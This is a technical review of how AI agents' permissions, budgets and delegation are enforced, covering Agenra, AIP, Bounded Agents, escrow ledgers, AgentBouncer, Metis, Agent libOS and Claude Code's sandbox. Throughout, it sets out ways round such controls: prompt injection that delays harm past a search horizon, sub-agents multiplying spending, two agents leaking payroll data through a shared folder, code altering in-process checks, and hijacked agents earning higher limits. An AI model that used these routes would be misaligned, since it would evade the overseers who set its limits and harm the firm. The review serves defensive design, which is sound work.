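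The number of traces grows exponentially with the maximum length H. With b choices at every step, there are 1 + b + b² + … + b^H traces. An agent with all eight channels permanently open has 73 traces at H = 2 and about 1.2 billion at H = 10. Nobody needs to list them in that case, because every sequence of actions is allowed. But under most realistic policies, an earlier action affects what the agent may do later, so a program has to explore the traces. Each step also has far more than eight choices once the model includes arguments and results.

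### Agenra's bounded search

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a system that carries out such a search. It combines a policy language with a checking program written in Lean, the proof assistant that also verified LLMbda's central theorem. Their main example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. Three kinds of rule depend on what has already happened:

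- **A quota** limits how often the agent may use a permission. Agenra charges it before the tool runs and gives no refund if the tool fails, because a failed send may still have reached Alice.
- **A slot** is a placeholder for a value that the agent has to discover, here Alice's address. Only a specified directory lookup can fill it. If a later lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task.
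- **An origin rule** requires an argument to come from a particular tool. The body of the message must be the output of the function that selects the report's public fields.

Every effect also needs permission from two lists, one belonging to the user and one set by the application.

Agenra searches ahead by running the same Lean functions that check live calls, but it replaces the tools with a developer-supplied list of possible results. It tries every combination of call, earlier result and approval up to a bound of k events, where an event is an admitted call or a reviewer's decision. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a completed search finds a state if and only if the model can reach it within k events. A completed search therefore reports every violation the model can reach within that bound, and no others.

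The developer defines both a bad outcome and a useful one. If Agenra's search finds the bad outcome, it returns the sequence of calls, which the developer can replay on the real tools. If it finds the useful outcome and not the bad one, the verdict is "bounded safe". If it finds neither, the verdict is "vacuous", since a policy that blocks everything would pass any test for harm alone. Agenra reports "unsupported" for inputs it cannot model and "inconclusive" if the search runs out of time or space.

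For the report task with six tools, the policy was vacuous at bounds of four and five events because a delivery takes six events (five tool calls and an approval). At a bound of six, the policy was bounded safe, and the search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds. At a bound of eight, the search visited 12.3 million nodes in 154 seconds. If the time kept growing at that rate, a bound of ten would take about eight hours. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only small workflows.

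The search did find deliberately introduced mistakes. When the sending quota was raised to two, it returned a sequence with two approved sends. It also found violations when the origin rule was removed, the set of recipients was widened or the approval requirement was dropped. Each violation also occurred when the sequence was replayed on the tools.

### When widening a permission removes options

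The latest version of the paper concentrates on changes to a policy. It shows that widening a permission can rule out some sequences of actions while allowing new ones, which is awkward for anyone who defines expansion by comparing reach. Suppose the firm's assistant may pay the cleaner once and the stationer once. The harness counts each payment against the first permission that fits, and the cleaner's permission comes first in the list. The bookkeeper then widens that permission to cover either supplier. If the assistant pays the stationer first, the harness counts the payment against the widened permission, so the assistant can now pay the stationer a second time but can no longer pay the cleaner.

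If each supplier has a separate channel, the assistant has five traces before the change and five after. The change removes "stationer, cleaner" and adds "stationer, stationer". Neither set contains the other, so the change would not be a policy expansion under Romanchuk and Bondar's formula, even though it permits a double payment.

Agenra checks whether a revision keeps every sequence that worked before. Of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept them and none of the 30 that did not. It also certified a real change in the app builder Dyad, which raised its free-message quota from five to ten. A revision that passes this check can still be unsafe, since raising the report task's sending quota to two keeps every old sequence but adds a forbidden one.

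These results come from the system's developers, who wrote the 51 revisions themselves. A model can also differ from the application. Dyad refunds a message that fails and resets the quota after a period of time, but its model does neither.

Tests with live agents used earlier policies without origin rules, and their results were less impressive. Fixed attacks led an unprotected Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped all of these, but so did a simpler check the developers wrote by hand. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without protection. In a separate trial of GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so the trial gave no evidence that Agenra helps.

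### What the search assumes about tools

The proof covers the model that the developer supplies, so it applies to the real system only if each tool has no effects beyond those declared for it. The search cannot find what an agent could reach through undeclared effects. Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a tool that deletes items in batches. When they registered it with fewer effects than it really had, Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

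The list of possible results also has to be complete. If the directory can return an address the developer left out, the search never explores what follows. A compromised directory can supply an attacker's address, and Agenra will put it in the slot. The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time, and the Python code that translates policies and invokes the tools is unverified.

The developer can also forget a rule. In the report task, the origin rule requires the message to come from the function that selects public fields, but does not restrict what goes into that function. An agent could pass it text from an attacker and send the result to Alice. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a second origin rule that closes this gap. A search would have suggested that rule only if the developer had already described sending Alice an attacker's text as a bad outcome.

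### Step k + 1

A policy that is "safe within k steps" may still let the agent do something forbidden at the next step. In the report task, one delivery takes six events, and a second send needs another approval and another call. The shortest forbidden sequence under the quota of two is therefore eight events long, so the policy would have passed as bounded safe in a search limited to six or seven events.

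An attacker can evade a search with a short horizon by delaying the harmful step. A planted instruction could tell the accounts assistant to save a note in the shared folder and act on it when it next processes invoices, perhaps hundreds of events later. Rerunning the search from the current state after every action moves the horizon forward. This helps if the firm can still refuse the harmful step once the search finds it, but not if an earlier step has already given a password to an outsider.

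A longer search can sometimes settle the question completely. If every action uses up a finite quota, the agent must eventually run out of permitted actions, and a search to that point covers every possible run. Shivakumar and colleagues checked their 51 revisions this way, using a separate program that explored every permitted sequence until the quotas ran out. The accounts assistant has no quota on reading mail, so its runs can continue indefinitely.

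## How do limits hold when authority is spent over time or passed to other agents?

Unlike the £500 limit, the £2,000 daily limit depends on a record of past spending. That record must stay correct when several agents spend at once, and when nobody knows whether a payment went through.

### Limits on an action, a total and a period

A limit on each action caps the damage from one mistake but not the number of mistakes. An assistant that makes one £500 payment a minute would spend £30,000 in an hour. A £2,000 limit on total spending would stop it after four payments. The harness must keep the running total where the model cannot change it, and must check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two £400 requests could both be checked against a total of £1,600 and both be approved, taking spending to £2,400.

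A time limit ends a permission at a set moment. If the assistant's payment credential expires at 5 p.m., a thief cannot use it after that. Expiry does not limit what the thief spends before then or reverse payments already made.

Suppose the assistant now starts three sub-agents to clear a backlog of invoices and gives each a copy of its own permission. If each sub-agent's spending is tallied separately, each can make four payments of £500. All 12 payments pass their checks and the firm spends £6,000, although no sub-agent has exceeded the limits set for the assistant.

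The firm can prevent this by counting all three sub-agents' payments against one shared total, so that the harness refuses the fifth £500 payment whichever sub-agent requests it. It can also divide the £2,000 into separate allowances of, say, £700, £700 and £600. The sub-agents then don't need to share any information, but one may run out while another has money it doesn't need.

### Attenuation

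Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it holds. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which enforces this rule with a signed token. The first block lists the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may delegate (three by default). Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the same permissions or narrower ones.

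In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrating agent with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50 and permission to search and browse. The research agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10 and permission to search. If the research agent tried to give the helper $1.00, the token would fail verification.

Each of these budgets is a ceiling for one token, not a running balance. When an agent presents a token, the verifier checks that the declared budget isn't negative but doesn't track spending. The research agent could therefore create 20 helpers with $0.10 each, which together could spend $2.00 from a budget of $0.50. Even a single helper could spend its $0.10 twice. Prakash says explicitly that the runtime, the software that runs the agents, is responsible for enforcing totals. The last block of a token can record what a task cost, but by default the agent that spent the money writes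 that record.

Prakash reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attempts in a test of six attacks, each repeated 100 times. The attacks included widening a permission, delegating too many times and presenting an expired token, but not overspending through several valid tokens.

### Blast radius along a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes budgets that carry over from one agent to the next. In this design, a gateway outside the model keeps a record of authority for each session. The record covers a chain that starts with a person and continues through an orchestrating agent to its sub-agents. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the gateway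 calculates the new scope:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only what both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. For example, suppose the accounts assistant delegates to a filing agent whose role covers the shared folder and the payroll system. The filing agent gets access only to the folder, because the assistant has no access to payroll.

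The gateway also enforces six ceilings, none of which can rise along the chain. They cover delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost.

Blast radius usually means the damage a compromised component could do. Muruaga defines it as a set of resources:

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

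Here pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain, and blast(r) is a score between 0 and 1 for resource r. β_max is the agent's ceiling, and β_consumed is the amount already used. The set contains every resource in the agent's scope whose score is within its remaining budget.

Muruaga proves that this set can never grow from one agent to the next:

1. The sub-agent's resources are a subset of the delegating agent's, because the gateway takes the intersection.
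2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher.
3. The sub-agent inherits the amount the delegating agent has consumed, so its own consumed total is at least as large.
4. The sub-agent's remaining budget is therefore no larger, and any resource that fits within it also fits within the delegating agent's.
5. Both parts of the definition have shrunk or stayed the same, so their intersection has too. The same argument applies at every later step.

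After delegation, a sub-agent's remaining allowance must not exceed that of the agent that delegated to it. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 1.0 has consumed 0.2 when it delegates to a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.7. That 0.2 also counts against the sub-agent's ceiling, so the sub-agent has 0.5 left. If the first agent then consumes another 0.6, it has only 0.2 left while the sub-agent still has 0.5, unless the gateway adds the new consumption to the sub-agent's total as well.

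The theorem also applies to only one line of delegation at a time. It compares each of the firm's three sub-agents with the assistant, but not their combined spending with the assistant's limit. A gateway that kept a single spending total for the session would prevent the £6,000 outcome, but the proof doesn't require such a gateway.

### How reliable are the resource scores?

Muruaga calculates each score from how many people or systems a resource affects (breadth), how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is:

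blast(r) = 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

The table gives Muruaga's illustrative scores. The last column shows what they would be if all three factors had equal weight.

| Resource | Breadth | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Default score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
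| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Under the default weights, an agent with 0.75 of its budget left could reach the customer record but not external email. Equal weights reversed this result. Muruaga doesn't explain the choice of default weights, so it is hard to say which result is better.

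Adding up the scores also produces odd results. Seven calendar edits use 0.98 of the budget, which is more than a single change to the production database uses. The score depends on the resource rather than the amount, so a £5 payment and a £500 payment from the same bank account would count equally.

By default, the ceiling falls by 30 per cent at each delegation. Starting from 1.0, it is 0.34 after three delegations, which is too low for the shared document. What an agent may do can therefore depend on the number of delegations, regardless of what its task requires. The theorem holds for any resource scores that stay the same along the chain, even if every score is zero, in which case the budget restricts nothing.

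Muruaga, an independent researcher, ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all had the expected outcome. No proof assistant has checked the theorems.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A shared tally can still allow overspending if the harness returns an agent's allowance to the pool too early, as Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose the firm allows two sub-agents £500 each. Sub-agent B pays a £500 invoice. Sub-agent A then sends a £500 payment, but the bank's reply gets lost. After waiting, the harness treats A as crashed and returns A's £500 to the pool. B spends it, then A's original payment completes, and the firm has spent £1,500 from a £1,000 budget.

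No matter how long the harness waits, it cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat the budget as credits held in escrow, each of which belongs to one agent at a time. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The software that keeps A's credits reserves £500 and records the supplier, the maximum amount and a unique key for the payment.
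2. Before sending anything, it moves the £500 into quarantine and signs a permit for the payment.
3. A gateway in front of the bank checks the permit. If the same request arrives again, perhaps because A has restarted and repeated it, the gateway returns the first result and does not pay twice.
4. The £500 leaves quarantine when the gateway provides a signed receipt, or signed proof that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later. If neither arrives, an operator can write the money off, but nobody can spend it again.

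A crash between the first two steps is harmless, because nothing has gone out and the software can cancel the reservation. After the second step, the money stays charged even if the request never left the machine. At every moment, the credits satisfy this equation:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

In the example, nothing is in transit or forfeited, so the other four amounts always add up to £1,000:

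| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm issues the credits | £1,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| B's payment completes | £500 | £0 | £0 | £500 |
| A reserves its payment | £0 | £500 | £0 | £500 |
| A's payment goes out | £0 | £0 | £500 | £500 |
| The reply gets lost and the wait ends | £0 | £0 | £500 | £500 |
| The receipt arrives | £0 | £0 | £0 | £1,000 |

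Two sub-agents can overspend a shared budget during a network partition, when two groups of machines lose contact with each other. Suppose the firm has £500 left that it has not assigned to either sub-agent. If each must be able to spend it without contacting the other, both may spend it, because neither can tell whether the other has received a request. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this. The firm can instead assign the £500 to one sub-agent in advance, or refuse to let either spend it until they are back in contact.

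The protocol requires every payment to go through the gateway, which must be able to enforce the maximum charge and report outcomes accurately. If a bank can't prove that a payment failed, the firm may have to leave the money in quarantine or write it off. If an agent's own report is the only evidence of a charge, the ledger will add up but may not match what the firm spent.

Zhu and Wang checked a bounded version of the protocol in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems, and explored its states with a separate JavaScript program. They also ran a prototype with two processes and an SQLite database while deliberately causing crashes. Spending stayed within the budget in every schedule they tried, including those with retries, duplicate messages, partitions and late completions. The tests also detected a deliberately broken version that refunded money after a timeout. But the prototype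 handles a simpler case than the full design, and they do not claim that its tests prove the code correct. They did not test it in production.

### The non-amplification theorem

An agent may also change while it holds a permission, for example by gaining a new tool or a memory that affects its behaviour. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives each grant an upper limit that only the user can raise. The agent's active permissions can expand or shrink within that limit, and the mediating layer removes any part that would exceed it. The permissions are leases, each listing a goal, a phase of the task, resources, types of effect and a maximum number of actions. A lease's scope is the set of effects of a permitted type that touch only permitted resources.

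The theorem states that, for any run π:

Effects(π) ⊆ ⋃ Scope(L), taken over every L in Granted(π)

Granted(π) is the set of ceilings that the user has issued. Every effect that the policy protects therefore falls within at least one of those ceilings, however often the agent changes or delegates. The proof relies on six premises:

- **Single-lease attribution.** The mediating layer assigns each action to one lease, which must permit all of its effects. It never combines two leases to justify one action.
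- **Complete mediation.** Protected effects come only from actions that the layer has admitted.
- **A sound view of the agent.** Before each action, the layer takes account of all relevant changes. Its estimate of what the agent could do under each lease leaves out nothing that the agent really could do.
- **Sound admission.** The layer admits an action only if the lease is still in force and the action passes every check. The requested effects and the layer's estimate must both fall within the lease's scope.
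- **Attenuating delegation.** A sub-agent's lease is no broader than its parent's lease or its subtask, and the chain of delegation is finite. A lease on different underlying terms needs a new grant from the user.
- **Monitor integrity.** The agent cannot change the layer, its stored leases or its log.

The proof from these premises is short. An action's real effects fall within the layer's estimate, the estimate falls within the lease's scope, and that scope falls within a ceiling the user issued.

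Zhang and Zhang show that limits can fail when the mediating layer lacks a sound view of the agent. In their example, the harness installs a network service without notifying the layer. The agent then runs software tests, which its lease permits, and the test program sends the results to an outside server. The layer applies its rules correctly, but its view of the agent is out of date, so the agent can repeat the leak without limit.

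The theorem limits the kinds of effect an agent can have, but not their total. A lease has a maximum number of actions, but three sub-agents could each receive the parent's maximum of four. Each of their 12 £500 payments would go to a known supplier and fall within the ceiling, so the theorem would still hold if the firm spent £6,000.

Zhang and Zhang's formal model clarifies what happens when an agent earns more authority through good behaviour. Suppose the firm starts the assistant at £100 per payment and raises the limit to £500 after 50 correct payments. A hijacked assistant could make 50 correct payments to get the higher limit. The firm should therefore assume that an attacker can reach £500, unless the increase depends on something the assistant can't produce, such as the bookkeeper's approval. Zhang and Zhang report no experiments.

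### Harm that needs more than one agent

Two agents can cause harm together that neither could cause alone. Suppose a payroll assistant can read the payroll file and write to a shared folder, and an accounts assistant can read that folder and email suppliers. If the payroll assistant saves salary figures in the folder, the accounts assistant can email them to a supplier, with both agents staying within their own permissions. A graph like Romanchuk and Bondar's would show this route if it included the shared folder.

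Attenuation doesn't block this leak, because neither agent has gained a permission. Prakash's protocol records who delegated to whom, which may help an investigator afterwards, but Prakash does not claim it stops agents from colluding within their permissions. The non-amplification theorem doesn't cover the leak either, because Zhang and Zhang bound individual effects rather than the flow of information between them.

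Muruaga's prohibited combinations address it more directly. The gateway records the types of action agents take in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair or longer sequence. A rule against reading payroll data, writing it to a shared folder and then sending a message would stop the leak at the last step. The rule is coarser than the labels in CaMeL or FIDES because it does not track which data the message contains. After the first two steps, it would also block a harmless reply to the stationer.

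Muruaga tested the combinations on single-agent benchmarks. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks through tools, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4 per cent of attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded. On AgentDojo, the full set of checks reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that needed review.

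The history also covers only one session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read the data in one session and sent it in another, and the gateway allowed it. If the firm runs its payroll and accounts assistants in separate sessions, the rule will miss the leak through the shared folder.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

Human attention is a limited budget too. The queue that Romanchuk and Bondar use for changes to an agent's powers applies equally to payments that need approval. For each hour:

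next backlog = max(0, current backlog + new requests − completed reviews)

Suppose each of the three sub-agents sends the bookkeeper 10 requests an hour, and she can review 20 an hour in total. The backlog grows by 10 an hour, so after an eight-hour day 80 requests are waiting. Even if no more arrive, she needs another four hours to clear them.

A backlog can also make a short time limit impractical. After two hours, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach the front of the queue. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so from then on a token issued with a request would expire before the bookkeeper reviewed it. The firm might be tempted to issue tokens that last longer, but that would give a thief more time to use a stolen one.

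The bookkeeper could clear the queue by spending less time on each request, but her reviews would then protect the firm less. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer. Making the sub-agents wait once the backlog reaches a set size would be safer. With a cap of 20 requests, no queued request waits more than an hour, and the three sub-agents together can send only as many requests as the bookkeeper can review.

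## Where should the mediating layer sit?

A firm could check an agent's payment request at several points between the agent and the bank. More information about what the request means is available near the agent, but checks closer to the bank are harder to avoid.

### One payment, six places

Suppose the assistant asks to pay the stationer £180, and the payment tool is an ordinary program that contacts the bank over the internet.

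The payment tool could call a checking library inside the agent's own process. The library can receive every detail, including the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. But it works only if the tool calls it, and other code in the same process could contact the bank without calling the library.

The harness receives the request before the tool starts. It can check the supplier, the £500 limit and the day's total, and compare the payment with what the bookkeeper asked for. It cannot tell whether the tool also does something else, such as uploading the supplier list. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that attackers often exploit this gap by using an approved tool to start a restricted one.

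A protocol gateway is a separate server between the harness and the firm's MCP servers. It can apply the same rules to several agents, but a shell command that contacts the bank bypasses it. The gateway also cannot control what an MCP server does after accepting a call. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that MCP's authorisation standard does not set rules for individual tools or arguments. The harness or the tool's server has to supply those rules.

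A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. A tool, a script and a shell command all need one to reach the bank. At this level, though, the request is only a connection to a numbered address, and its contents are usually encrypted, so a check cannot distinguish a £180 payment from a £4,800 one, or either from a balance request.

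The network exit is a proxy that all outgoing traffic must use. It can limit the assistant to the bank and the mail server. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can read the amount.

Finally, the bank receives the payment order. It can refuse any payment above £500, whichever program sent the order, and money can't leave that account any other way. But the bank doesn't know whether the bookkeeper asked for the payment, and it can't protect the shared folder.

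| Place | What a check there can inspect | What it misses | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | arguments and details of the task | code that doesn't call the library | any code in the same process |
| Harness | tool calls, the user's request, earlier steps | what a tool does after it starts | anyone who can change the harness or its settings |
| Protocol gateway | calls made over the protocol | shell commands, built-in tools, the server's own actions | the gateway's administrator, or anyone who can connect the harness directly to the servers |
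| System calls | files, programs and connections used by every process it covers | the purpose of an action, encrypted contents | the machine's administrator |
| Network exit | destinations, and contents if it decrypts them | changes on the machine itself | the network's administrator |
| Service that owns the resource | the operation and the account behind it | the agent's task, everything outside the service | the service's owner, or the firm's administrator there |

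The firm can use several of these at once. Silverlock recommends combining the harness and the network because they fail differently, so the network's rules should still apply to a request that exploits a bug in the harness.

### Why a check inside the agent's process is weak

An operating system separates processes from one another, but the parts of a single process share memory and permissions. If code written by the agent runs in the same process as a check, that code can generally alter or bypass the check. It can also use any credential the process holds. Such a check fails Anderson's requirements that it be tamper-proof and always invoked.

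Moving the check to a separate process adds little protection if both processes run under the bookkeeper's login, because the agent's code could still edit the rules or stop the checking process. Either the check needs to run under its own account, or the agent's code needs to run in a sandbox that blocks access to the rules and the checking process.

For the same reason, the sandbox in Claude Code stops shell commands from changing Claude Code's own settings files. Anthropic explains that a command that could change them could grant itself permissions. NVIDIA wants agents to be unable to edit such files even when the user approves.

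A mediating library that runs in the agent's process can catch a misread amount, but it can't catch hostile code unless a compiler restricts the agent's code, as in TACIT.

### AgentBouncer checks system calls

A harmless-looking tool call can hide a harmful action. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks a code change, as advertised, and then deletes a system file containing group passwords. Neither the call nor the tool's output reveals the deletion.

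Their system, AgentBouncer, runs outside the container where the agent's tools run. It handles each operation in these steps:

1. The Linux kernel pauses the system call and passes it to AgentBouncer.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request during this task. It then tries a list of 60 permitted patterns, such as running standard system programs, and any earlier permission that covers a whole folder.
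3. If nothing matches, it asks a language model called the arbiter. The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested operation.
4. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe. For the rest, the less clearly the task needs the operation, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.
5. The kernel performs the operation or returns a permission error, and the agent receives an explanation of any refusal by the arbiter.

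A system call contains little information about a web request, so AgentBouncer forces outside connections through its own proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and submits their addresses and contents to the same procedure.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: text planted in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. Of the resulting 340 attacks on a coding agent, 99.4 per cent succeeded without a defence and 10.6 per cent with AgentBouncer. Drift, a defence that compares tool calls with a plan, let through 83.5 per cent, including every attack that did not rely solely on text planted in the task. AgentSentinel, which monitors events on the machine but reacts only after they happen, let through 33.8 per cent, and in 24 cases it killed the responsible process after the full harm had occurred.

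AgentBouncer had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, with 72.9 per cent completed with it and 71.5 per cent without it. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls still worked, for example by showing a user's number instead of a name. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and model costs rose by 38 per cent, or about a third of a US cent.

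Those costs depend heavily on the stored decisions. An average task produced 28,167 requests, and the arbiter decided about eight of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the arbiter would take more than 25 hours per task. Removing the arbiter and refusing everything outside the fixed list stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks.

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that did not look harmful by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell's start-up file succeeded, because the arbiter could check which file the program would change but not what it would write. The arbiter also reads the user's task, so an attacker can plant text there to try to influence its decisions. Attacks with planted text succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per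 cent for the others.

Joos and Pradel tested one agent design and have not yet released their code or data, so nobody else can easily check these results.

### Metis checks typed events in the harness

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) puts the gate higher up, where it can use the tool's name and arguments. It converts the output of different model providers into a common form, in which each tool call is an event with an identifier, a tool name and structured input. The gate then returns allow, ask or deny before the harness runs anything.

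Like Agentao, the gate applies its rules in a fixed order. It applies planning mode's restrictions first, so that an old permission cannot authorise a change while the agent is only meant to plan. It then checks protected files and secrets, ordinary rules, permitted folders and the session's default. Built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through the same register, which reduces the risk that an agent will find an unchecked way to do the same thing.

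Metis also waits for every answer in a batch before starting any of the calls. If a batch contains the assistant's calls to save an invoice and make a £520 payment, the harness does not save the invoice until the bookkeeper has answered the question about the payment. If she refuses the payment, that call returns an error to the model. However, Metis does not undo changes. In one fault test, a tool changed some data and then failed, and the change remained.

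The evidence for Metis's protection is slight. Yu, an independent researcher, tested ten permission decisions across five routes, including the shell and MCP. All ten were correct, but the test did not involve carrying out any of the actions. In a separate test of sub-agents, a copy of the gate and a restricted tool list together blocked one unauthorised action, which went ahead when Yu removed both.

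Yu reports that Metis took a median of 14.1 milliseconds to run a set of calls in parallel and 26.0 milliseconds to run them one at a time. This comparison measures the benefit of parallel calls, not the overhead of the gate. Yu ran no attack benchmark. The guarantees also hold only if tools describe their effects accurately, so Metis would not catch the file deletion in Joos and Pradel's example.

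### Agent libOS keeps authority in the runtime

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses agents that acquire new tools, start other agents and save copies of themselves. The runtime, which is the software that runs the agent, holds the permissions, budgets and credentials. A new tool changes what the agent can request but gives it no new authority over existing resources.

The runtime admits an operation r by a process p only if every part of this condition is true:

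OpAdmit(p, r) = live ∧ capability ∧ task ceiling ∧ (policy or approval) ∧ budget ∧ typed operation

The £180 payment can go ahead only if the assistant's process is still running and holds a capability for the bank account. The payment must also fall within the current task's limits, fit the remaining budget and use a recognised payment operation. It must either satisfy a rule or have the bookkeeper's approval, but her approval cannot make up for a missing capability. If the operation sends data out, the runtime also checks secrecy and integrity labels like those in FIDES.

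Zhang places these checks at the operation that touches the resource. A check in the wrapper around one tool would not cover another tool that reached the same resource directly. The runtime records each operation before starting it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the runtime marks it as unknown and does not repeat the operation automatically, much as Zhu and Wang's ledger does with a payment whose receipt is missing.

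Agent libOS completed all 33 scripted tasks without wrongly refusing anything, and none of its 119 recorded effects was unauthorised. Three simplified designs that put checks in wrappers or relied on tool categories each met the safety criteria in 39.4 per cent of the tasks. Zhang built these designs without the parts under test, so the comparison shows why those parts matter but does not measure how well commercial wrappers work. All 12 longer runs with a real model, some of which contained planted instructions, met the safety and task criteria.

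Zhang says that Agent libOS is not an operating-system sandbox. If it starts a local MCP server, that server runs with the full rights of the host account, and an interpreter with permission to run can start other programs with the same rights. Zhang makes no claim about speed.

| System | Test | Protection | Tasks completed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | 340 attacks on a coding agent | attack success 99.4% → 10.6% | 71.5% → 72.9% | 79% more time, 38% more model cost |
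| Metis | ten permission decisions, without carrying them out | 10 of 10 correct | no comparison of the gate | not measured |
| Agent libOS | 33 scripted tasks | 0 of 119 effects unauthorised | 33 of 33 | not measured |
| Agent libOS | 12 runs with a real model | 12 of 12 met the safety criteria | 12 of 12 | not measured |

The systems' developers produced all these results. Only AgentBouncer's come from a large set of attacks on a working agent.

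### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The position of a check matters less if attempts to bypass it fail. If the assistant's scripts can read the access key for the bank, they can bypass the payment tool or send the key to an outsider, who can use it from another machine. If only the mediating layer has the key, a script that contacts the bank directly cannot log in. Uploading a file to a public website needs no key from the firm, so the firm still needs a network rule to block such uploads.

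Credential brokering is the practice of attaching a credential only after a request has left the agent's environment. Anthropic describes an optional version in Claude Code:

1. A shell command reads a placeholder where it would normally find an access token.
2. It sends a request containing the placeholder to a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the token may go to that destination.
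4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

A project's own files cannot switch this on, because a hostile project could otherwise have the real token sent to an attacker's server. Users still have to configure it carefully, because if they mask only part of a file and the search pattern finds no match, the whole file stays readable by default.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same arrangement for outside services. It warns that a secrets manager does not protect a key if other software then copies the key into the agent's environment. Code that the agent writes can still read OpenAI's own environment key, but that key only permits connecting an environment.

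Silverlock would also tie each credential to one task and to a second key that only the harness holds, so that a stolen credential is useless on its own. The existing standard for proving possession of that second key covers a request's web address and method but not its contents, so the same proof would be valid for a payment of £180 or £4,800. The harness has to finalise the whole request before checking it and then send exactly that request.

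An agent can misuse a key through a proxy even when it cannot see the key. A proxy that adds the bank's key to any request for the bank's website is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The component that attaches the key should also check the supplier and the amount.

### What current coding agents do

Claude Code combines permission rules with a sandbox. It checks the text of a request against the rules before the tool runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox on a shell command, and on any programs the command starts, while they are running. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder and a temporary folder. It has no direct network connection, so it must use a proxy that checks the destination against a list.

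Anthropic's documentation also shows that the sandbox's protection depends heavily on its settings. The sandbox is off until the user enables it. Even then, commands can read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials. Claude Code's own file tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

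The proxy normally accepts the destination name that a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may therefore be able to reach sites not on the list. A user's approval of a new site lasts for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers this inadequate and recommends asking about every connection that would break the isolation rules.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, claims that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but the documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". Anthropic says the shell sandbox is not sufficient alone for unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

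Organisations also have to decide which settings their staff can change. The University of Vermont tells its users that they cannot override an administrator's permission rule that blocks a file, but they can expand what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic provides a separate setting that prevents users from expanding this read access.

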